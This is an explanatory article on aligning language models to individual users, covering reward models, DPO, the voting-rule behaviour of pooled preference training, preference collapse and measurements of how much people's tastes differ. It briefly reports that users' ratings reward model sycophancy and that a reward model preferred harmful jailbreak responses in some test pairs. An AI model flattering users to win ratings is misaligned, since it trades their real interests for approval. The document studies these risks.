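# Aligning a general-purpose language model to an individual user

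## What it means to align a model to one person

In work on language models, alignment means steering a model towards human values, goals or preferences. Personalised alignment means making a model's behaviour fit the preferences and interests of one user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as matching a single individual in both content and style. Companies, however, mostly train one model to behave acceptably for everybody and serve it to all their users. Methods for fitting a model to one person reuse or alter the steps of that ordinary training, so those steps come first here.

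### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying those probabilities along a whole response gives the probability of the response given the prompt, written p(response | prompt). Developers first train a very large network to do this on text from the web and elsewhere, producing a base model. Base models are awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009.

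Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. First, people, or nowadays mostly other models, write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the network to predict those answers word by word. Lambert estimates that the 2022 recipe used roughly 10,000 examples and that Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, used about a million. Tülu 3 405B completes the line about 2006 with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms, then stops.

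Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a person picks one of two responses the model produced for the same prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers, so people still do this for current systems. AI models now make many of these judgements too, but outsiders do not know the proportions. Training keeps the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, usually with no record of who chose. The chooser is then part of the hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is never given to the model being trained.

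Comparisons cover only a small fraction of the responses a model might give. To generalise from them, developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a response. It usually starts as a copy of the partly trained assistant, with a small added layer that takes the network's reading of a prompt and response and outputs a single number, the reward r.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices:

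P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction. Training adjusts a single reward function r, shared by everyone, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If r puts a response one point ahead and the person chose it, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other response, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

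Next comes reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give that as a reason for penalising drift from the starting model; another is that an unrestrained model can collapse into giving the same few high-scoring answers. The quantity to maximise is therefore

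average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the average, over the new model's own responses, of log(new probability / old probability), and β sets how heavily it is penalized. The best trade-off has an exact solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the starting model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20%, and the short one has a reward one point higher. The short answer's probability rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and nearly 100% with β at 0.1.

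Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to show that a response's reward must be β × log(new / old), where old and new are the response's probabilities, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. In the example with β at 0.5, the short answer went from 20% to 65% and the long one from 80% to 35%, and the formula gives a reward gap of one point. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model lets developers train the assistant directly on the comparisons. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat the reinforcement learning version at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it at summaries and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, writing three years later, says methods based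 on reinforcement learning still perform better, but rates DPO as far simpler and cheaper. The lower cost matters a lot if every user is to have their own training run.

Full training recipes in 2026 have many more stages than this, and a growing share of the computing goes to training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Personal taste has little to do with whether a proof is right, so it shapes the model mainly through the examples and the comparisons.

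A trained model can still adapt to examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed this with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. The prompt contained worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

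Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a dataset chosen for some purpose. Training on example answers and DPO are both forms of fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, and warned that a model fine-tuned on narrow data may rely on accidental patterns in it. Later work needed fewer examples, but one user rarely supplies thousands.

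### One request from two people

Ines and Tom share a flat and have drafted a letter asking their landlord to return a deposit. Each pastes the draft into the same assistant from a separate account and asks for comments. Ines wants two blunt lines that name the worst fault and tell her whether to send it. Tom wants a patient walk through each paragraph, with reasons for every change and some suggested wording. Neither is wrong about what good comments are. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a similar difference between users who want concise definitions and users who want detailed explanations, and calls it legitimate rather than a dispute about quality.

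Because the two prompts and the model's weights are identical, p(response | prompt) is the same for Ines and Tom. Random sampling may give them different comments, but Ines is no more likely than Tom to get a short one. If the model writes short comments half the time, each of them gets the preferred kind half the time. Raising the share of short comments to 80% gives Ines the kind she prefers 80% of the time, but Tom gets his only 20% of the time. A compromise, such as two blunt lines with the detail underneath, might be acceptable to both without being what either likes best.

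A more capable model would still have this problem, because the missing fact is not in its input. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) describes the general condition, in which an assistant has no representation of the person beyond the context it receives. Real prompts usually contain more information than this one. Phrasing, spelling and earlier turns of a conversation all reveal something about the writer, and an assistant can always ask for more.

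Personalised alignment replaces p(response | prompt) by

p(response | prompt, user)

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea one word at a time, as the probability of the next word given the text so far and the user. The reward also depends on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as r(prompt, response, user), and defines the task as finding, for each user, the behaviour with the highest average reward by that user's own standard. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the target of ordinary alignment as the average of the personal targets. If the right share of short comments is 95% for Ines and 5% for Tom, the average is 50%, the same as in the coin toss.

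In practice, a model is aligned to some record of the user, such as settings she typed, ratings she gave or conversations she had, and the fit can be no better than that record. Even a model that fits her preferences well may not serve her well. For example, she may enjoy a long critique of a letter but be better off hearing that it is fine. Kirk and colleagues expressly decline to assume that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

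### Four things that are not the same

If Ines adds "two lines, be blunt" to her request, an ordinary assistant will write two blunt lines. This is instruction-following, and p(response | prompt) covers it because her preference is in the prompt. Personalisation begins when the assistant gives her two blunt lines on the next letter without being told how to write it. Instruction-following and personalisation overlap, however. Kirk and colleagues count explicitly stated preferences among the signals a personalised model can use, and a saved instruction that the system attaches to every request is close to the simplest form of personalisation.

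*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, in which the persona is the user's. Lambert, for example, shows versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers trained to be sarcastic, caring or poetic, and the sarcastic one is sarcastic with everyone. Personalisation also differs from imitating the user. A model that copied Ines perfectly could write the landlord a letter in her style and still not help her see what was wrong with the draft.

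Demographic matching guesses a person's preferences from age, sex, country or education, but two people could share all of these and still want opposite things. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared personalizing by values with personalizing by demographics. They used 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey, each recording how much weight a person gives to a standard set of basic values, and 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict. Selecting the values relevant to each question and fitting the response to them worked better than describing the person's demographics. It also worked better than giving the model the entire profile, so part of the gain came from the selection. Group data can still help temporarily with new users, who have given little feedback, because similar people may have given plenty.

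Another option is to let users choose among ready-made models, perhaps one terse and one thorough. Kirk and colleagues call personalised alignment "adaptive not selective" and compare it to tailoring, where an off-the-shelf suit may fit well, especially on someone of average build, but a bespoke one is cut to the wearer. Two ready-made models would be enough for Ines and Tom until Ines wants bluntness about letters and patience about tax, because someone would then have to provide a model with that combination.

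### The prompt and the weights

Information about a user can go into the prompt or into the model's weights. The prompt can hold saved instructions, examples of the user's past choices, or facts from earlier conversations. Systems that search a store of the user's old messages also use the prompt, because they add the text they retrieve to it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between sessions. A change to the prompt takes effect immediately, and deleting the added text reverses it.

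A model can have facts about a user and still lack the relevant ones. Litvak and Liu gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, thirty requests for advice from ten invented people, with and without facts about the person in the prompt. The facts made all five models' responses more useful and less sycophantic. However, the rate of fabricated information rose from at most 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%, and the responses mentioned less of the important information that was still missing. Another model scored the responses and the people were fictional, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact rates.

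A developer can also store a user's preferences in weights instead of in the prompt. One way is to train a user adapter, a small set of extra weights for one person. Another is to learn a user vector, a short list of numbers that makes a shared model apply that person's preferences. Training takes up no room in the prompt and may change the model's behavior more deeply. Lambert reports that fine-tuning gives a model a more robust character than prompting does, though that evidence concerns the model's own personality rather than a user's tastes. A few methods don't fit exactly into either category. For example, Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried steering, which shifts the network's internal activity while it generates text.

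Gârbacea expects hybrids to work best, with the prompt describing the immediate situation and training capturing stable, long-term preferences. One saved sentence can express Ines's taste for two blunt lines without any training. Training is easier to justify when a user cannot state a preference and reveals it only through her choices.

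## How pooled training hides individual preferences

Pooled training means training one model on many people's feedback, with no information about who gave which judgement. People often describe the resulting model as serving the average user. "Average" can mean at least three things here, and they can lead to different answers. The kind of average that training aims for matters a good deal to anyone with unusual tastes.

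### Three averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college in the United States. Most users come from richer families and prefer other responses, so most of the feedback goes against mentioning the grant, and the assistant learns to leave it out.

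Suppose 20% of the students gain 10 units of benefit from a response that mentions the grant, and the other 80% lose 1 unit because it wastes their time.

One kind of average is a mixture. A base model scores best in training when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If a fifth of the college advice in its training text comes from writers who always mention the grant, and the other writers never do, the model should mention it about a fifth of the time:

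p(response | prompt) = sum over kinds of writer of (share of that kind) × p(response | prompt, kind)

Each kind of writer keeps a share of the model's probability, based on how common that kind is among the people who wrote the text, not among the people who use the assistant. These shares change with evidence. If 20% of writers would mention the grant, and the prompt contains a remark that those writers make four times as often as everyone else, the correct probability of mentioning the grant rises from 20% to 50%.

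Another kind is the mean of people's utilities, where a utility measures how much a response is worth to a person. Including the grant raises the mean by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. On this measure the assistant should mention the grant to everybody, because the large benefit to the students who need it outweighs the total loss to the others.

The remaining kind is the winner of a vote. When students are shown the two responses, 80% pick the one without the grant. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of leaving the grant out. The calculation doesn't use the 10 units, so the learned reward would be the same if they were 1,000. Post-training pushes the model towards the response with the higher reward, which is the winner of the vote.

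That calculation assumes that every student reliably picks the response that is better for them. If people choose with some noise, the votes partly reflect how strongly they feel, because those with a mild preference more often pick the response that is worse for them. If each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same utilities as before, the 80% vote to omit the grant only 73% of the time, while the 20% almost always vote to include it. The overall vote for omission falls to about 58% and the reward gap to 0.34, so omission still gets the higher reward.

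### Why pooled comparisons work like an election

With only two responses, the majority wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what happens with many. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. In the grant example, z is family income, but it could also be the instructions a rater was following, the day of the week or a lapse of attention. Across the dataset, the probability that a beats b is the share of hidden contexts in which u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), with ties counting as half.

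A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training reduces the loss until no change to any single reward would reduce it further. For a response a, that happens when

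average over b of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the reward model's predicted win rate for a, and the right side is a's win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. Both averages include a tie of a with itself, so that every response is compared with the same set. Raising r(a) always raises the left side, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

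Borda's rule can pass over the option that most people like best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model trained on their comparisons would rank red first, even though three of the five like blue best.

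The blue supporters could change this result by lying. If all three claimed to like green better than red, red would drop to 4 points, green would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive to lie.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response whatever score fits best. A real reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so changing one score changes others. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues showed that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

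The voting rule also depends on how developers prepare the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several people's judgements of a pair to a majority verdict before training. This replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests a response wins. Under Copeland's rule, blue comes first because it beats both red and green by three votes to two. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that training also follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Deployed models may therefore not all follow Borda's rule, but each follows some voting rule, whether or not anybody chose it. An and Du (2026) make this point about training objectives in general in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

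### What a vote leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that voting and mean utility rank responses identically when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently of the others. Tired raters who misjudge each response by a random amount would roughly meet this condition, and their errors average out. Differences in taste usually don't meet it. Someone who values short comments unusually highly probably values long ones unusually little, so the variation is not independent. In the grant example, the variation is also much larger for one response than for the other.

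Pooled training can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility in every pair. In a counterexample from the same work, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everybody. Their mean utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The majority agrees with that order: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. However, B wins 65% of its pairings and A wins only 60%, because 90% of people prefer B to C. Training therefore ranks B first, although its mean utility is less than half of A's.

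Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover mean utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. Their example uses two populations choosing between a response worth 0 to everybody and an alternative that people disagree about. In the first population, the alternative is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its mean utility is +1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean utility is −1. Both populations split 50/50 when asked to choose. An algorithm given only these choices must therefore produce the same ranking for both, which is wrong for at least one.

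Their proof assumes that people never choose wrongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study people who sometimes do, and whose mistakes carry some information about how much they care. They describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical" representative user, and measure how much real users can lose when a model serves that user. Their measure, called distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest.

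Utilities in the analysis run from 0 to 1, and a number s sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. Someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one with probability sigmoid(s), which is 99.3% when s is 5. If each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. With s at 5, even the best method delivers only about 40% of the achievable average utility for some population. Standard reward training does worse, with a distortion of at least about s for large s. When the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially in s.

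In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since defended the standard method. They show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to write. Where the two match, the loss grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that diverse preferences do not usually make the method break down.

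That guarantee applies to the average, and a high average can hide poor results for a minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore studies whether the guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups of users at once. Even a guarantee for every group would not cover a person whose tastes differ from those of her groups.

Much of this loss occurs during data collection, before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out what types of people there are and in what proportions. They add that how long someone takes to choose gives information about how strong their preference is. A developer who kept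 an anonymous label linking each person's choices would therefore retain a lot of the information that pooled training discards.

### Detecting hidden context in the data

Most existing datasets have no such labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect that something is missing from them, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one reward per response, the model outputs a range of possible rewards, described in the simpler version by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted choice is then

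P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a has a mean one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people choose a 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, the prediction is 64%. A wide range for a response suggests that people judge it very differently, or that the same person judges it inconsistently.

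The explained variance, r², summarises a whole dataset. It is the variance of the means across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. A value of 1 would mean that the response alone determines how much people like it. Lower values mean that hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Mixing the two sets without labelling the criterion makes it hidden context. At first the prompts still revealed the criterion, because most of those in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B. Explained variance was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the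 harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. A second version of the method, which spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets.

The drop in r² is convincing because nothing in the training data named the criteria. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because the two versions give quite different figures for the same data. The researchers also created this disagreement themselves, between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different tastes. r² would fall both when two users disagree and when one user can't decide, so a low value doesn't show how much personalising would help.

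The ranges can help a reward model avoid preferring harmful responses. The team collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful output. The standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. Using the ten-level version and scoring each response by the bottom end of its range cut that to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Applied to Ines and Tom, the same method might show that long comments divide opinion, but it would not show which of them wants long comments.

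### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

A reward gap of ln 4 still contains the minority, because anyone who puts it back into the Bradley-Terry formula gets 80% and 20%. The minority mostly disappears in the next step, when the developer trains the assistant to earn high rewards. With a drift penalty of β, the best trade-off makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). For two responses that start out equally likely, the new odds are

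e^(ln 4 / β) = 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the vote. They rise to 16 to 1 when β is 0.5, and to 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one, when β is 0.1. The table gives the majority response's share for this vote and two closer ones.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

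Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no drift penalty, even a 51/49 split in preferences leads to a model that always gives the majority's answer. They call this extreme outcome preference collapse, and it can happen without a flaw in the reward model or a bug in the training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the same point about weak drift penalties, under which the objective itself favors a narrow set of responses.

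The drawback of a strong penalty is that it preserves the starting model's biases. Suppose the starting model gives a short answer 99% of the time and a long one 1% of the time, while 80% of people prefer the long one. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1, the trained model still gives the long answer only 4% of the time. Xiao and colleagues found similarly lopsided starting odds for many pairs of responses in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole response.

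Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that an optimally trained assistant reproduces the reward model's percentages. With an adjustment needed to stop the models from writing nonsense, the mismatch between the assistant's percentages and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But even a perfect match would only restore the mixture of preferences, which is the same for Ines and Tom.

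Real training may not reach the million-to-one figure that the formula predicts, because developers often stop early. Xiao and colleagues also concede that learned rewards are frequently wrong in scale, in which case dividing by β may partly correct them instead of exaggerating a true preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that whether the optimum is narrower than the range of human responses depends on the reward, the starting model and the human responses chosen for comparison. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size in any particular assistant.

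Even a milder version could make a model harder to personalise. In the base model's mixture, a remark four times as common among the minority raised the grant's probability from 20% to 50%. If a model started at one in a million and updated in the same way, the remark would raise the probability only to four in a million. Spectrum Tuning, discussed further under few-shot adaptation, is meant to keep a trained model responsive to such evidence.

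### When nobody's favourite wins

The pooled winner can be a response that no user ranks first, unlike in the cases so far. For example, there might be four sets of comments on the landlord letter: T is terse, D is detailed, M is a medium-length compromise, and X is a slightly worse version of M. Half the users, like Ines, rank them T, M, X, D from best to worst, and the other half, like Tom, rank them D, M, X, T.

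M splits the vote evenly with T and with D, and every user prefers it to X, so it wins an average of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 2/3 of its pairings. T and D each win half of theirs, and X wins a third. By the Borda theorem, M gets the highest reward, even though no user ranks it first. Solving the equation from the proof gives M a reward about 0.53 points higher than that of T or D. If all four start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model produces M 99% of the time.

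M wins only because X is included. Without X, M, T and D would each win half of their pairings. If X were replaced by a slightly worse version of T that everyone ranked just below T, T would win two thirds of its pairings and M only half. The users' opinions of T, M and D are the same in all three cases.

Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies among the responses people compare. This matters in practice because those responses usually come from a language model, which tends to write many variants of a few basic answers. Giving less weight to responses that have many near-copies fixes the problem, but someone then has to decide how to measure similarity.

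There is a good reply on behalf of M. An assistant that knows nothing about the user has to give some answer, and one that everybody finds acceptable may be the best bet. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support; the classic complaint is that this rewards blandness. Suppose each user's favourite is worth 10, M is worth 8, X is worth 7 and the opposite extreme is worth 0. M then gives everybody 8, while T and D each average 5. Always choosing M is plainly the better policy here, and it spares half the users an answer that is worthless to them. Deferring to those who feel most strongly has its own dangers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because the most extreme preferences in a population may be harmful ones. (Whether a majority should settle contested moral questions for everyone is a separate matter, for the section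 on what should adapt to the user.)

However, the reply depends on the numbers. If M were worth 3 and X were worth 2, the rankings would be the same and M would still win, but T and D would be better on average. If the assistant knows it is writing for Ines, replacing M with her favourite gains her 2 units in the first case and 7 in the second. A single pooled vote can't show which case is real. Finding out requires repeated choices from the same people, which also show whether their preferences are stable.

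## How much people differ and how stable their preferences are

Developers align a model to an individual using that person's repeated choices, but the same choice can mean several things. For example, a user might resent the long work emails an assistant drafts for her but send them unedited because she doesn't have time to cut them. A developer who looked only at her log would see that she accepts every long draft.

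### Habit, preference, endorsed preference and interest

A habit is what someone usually does, and Marta usually accepts long drafts. A preference is what she chooses when she has a real choice, and she would choose a short draft if the assistant offered her both. An endorsed preference is a preference she wants to have. On a calm day, she might decide that she likes short emails because she is impatient, and wish she were more willing to explain her reasons to colleagues. An interest is what is good for her, which depends on facts she may not know, such as whether anyone reads past her first paragraph.

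A log of the email drafts Marta accepts is evidence of her habits, and side-by-side comparisons of drafts are evidence of her preferences. To learn what she endorses, someone has to ask her, preferably when she isn't rushing through her email. Evidence about her interests comes from what happens after she sends the emails. A model trained on her log would write only long drafts, so the log would never contain evidence that she prefers short ones.

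PRISM is a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from 21 language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought 530 of those people back two years later to talk to four models side by side. In 72% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. Their behaviour predicted their stated favourite much less well. The model they spoke to first, or typed most to, matched it only about 30-39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

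What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues found that, with response length held constant, ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale. They did not measure long-term effects, but they warn that people may be rewarding behaviour that harms them later.

### Room for personalisation

Fitting a model to one person helps only if people disagree with each other and agree with themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call room for personalisation:

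room = how consistently a person chooses − how well a pooled model predicts that person's choices

One study compared eight methods of predicting individual choices on three datasets, mostly using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The methods ranged from one pooled reward model for everyone to a separate reward model for each user. In between were several shared models that take some account of who is choosing.

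In the P-SOUPS dataset, simulated users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, judged by the five human annotators who labelled the most pairs. PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues counted the pairs of responses on which at least one user disagreed with the majority, and the pairs on which at least 30% did. They also measured how often each user's choice matched the majority label.

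| Dataset | Users | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Match with majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51-59% |
| TL;DR | 5 human | 49% | 27% | 81-87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33-93% |

The share of heavily disputed pairs is a poor measure of how badly a pooled model would serve any one user. PersonalLLM has the fewest such pairs, yet it contains the user whom a pooled model would serve worst, one who rejects the majority's choice two times in three. A lone dissenter among eight users is only 12.5% of them, well short of the 30% threshold for a heavily disputed pair.

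Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements for TL;DR, so they could not measure consistency. By analogy with reliability scores for surveys, they suggest that people probably repeat their own choices at most 90% of the time. If so, personalization could improve on the majority label by at most 3 points for the annotator it matches 87% of the time, and by at most 9 points for the one it matches 81% of the time. The same ceiling would leave up to 57 points for the PersonalLLM user at 33%.

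The estimate of 3 to 9 points is rough and may be too low, because a person's choices can be more predictable than they are repeatable. If someone picks response A nine times in ten, independently each time, and is asked twice, she makes the same choice both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A model that always predicts A is right 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a person who repeats 90% of her choices could be predictable up to 95% of the time, which would raise the room for improvement on TL;DR to between 8 and 14 points.

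The majority label also includes the annotator's own vote. If all five annotators judged every pair, the table implies that they split three to two on 27% of pairs, where switching any one majority vote would have changed the label. Predicting each annotator's choice from the other four, with ties broken at random, would lower the average match from about 85% to 77%.

In the experiments, though, any extra room for personalising on TL;DR made little difference. Nearly all the methods, including the pooled model, did about equally well. The gains from personalising were largest on P-SOUPS. On PersonalLLM, the pooled model failed the user at 33%, and a separate reward model fixed that. Fitting users this way also reduced safety and reasoning ability, which a later section covers. Gains therefore rose with the room for personalising, as Dong and colleagues predicted, but three datasets are weak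 evidence of a trend.

Some dissent may also be error rather than taste, but a rejected response is often one that somebody could sensibly want. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe a person who would prefer the response that annotators had rejected. One prompt was about whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. The chosen response was yes, and the rejected one added that they may need individual packaging, which a practical person might want to know. A student who rated 80 of the descriptions found people who preferred rejected responses about as plausible as those who preferred chosen ones, but judged them less common. In a dataset of advice questions, the descriptions attached to rejected responses tended to mention directness and concision, which Ines also prefers. The study doesn't prove that the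 actual dissenters had such reasons.

### Why simulated users make the room look larger

P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM use simulated users whose preferences never change, so their consistency is perfect and the ceiling in the formula is 100%. Compared with a 90% ceiling, this increases the room for improvement from 57 to 67 points for the PersonalLLM user at 33%, and from zero to 7 points for the user at 93%.

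The disagreement is artificial too. P-SOUPS deliberately gives its users opposing wishes, so a majority vote among them is close to random. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) tried to collect responses of similarly high quality, on which they expected people's tastes to differ. They then created users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. A single setting controls how much the mixtures differ, and therefore how much the users disagree. With the settings they used, a majority of users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts. When they instead prompted a reward model to judge as various described people would, there was a majority on close to 90% of the prompts.

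Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their users are not faithful copies of people. They wanted a hard test for personalisation methods, and strong disagreement among users is useful for that, but it can't show how much a real user would gain from personalisation.

TL;DR has real annotators but a narrow task. PRISM is closer to ordinary use because participants wrote their own prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings from 1,396 people and tried to predict held-out choices. Adding information about the person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points.

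That result is discouraging for personalisation, but it was partly due to a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues found that people differed stably in what they rewarded, especially in how much they cared about length, but that the median participant's six conversations were too few to estimate one person's taste well. The room for personalisation is an upper limit on what a method can gain, and a method with little data on each person may gain almost nothing.

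### Whether demographics can stand in for the person

Demographic matching can work only if facts such as age and country are good predictors of a person's tastes. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten datasets in which people rated texts for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. The raters' characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings in any dataset, even though some datasets recorded attitudes and habits as well as demographics. By comparison, similar kinds of characteristics explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

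Hu and Collier's simple regression ignored combinations of characteristics, so a language model might find patterns that it missed. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received an arbitrary number identifying the rater instead.

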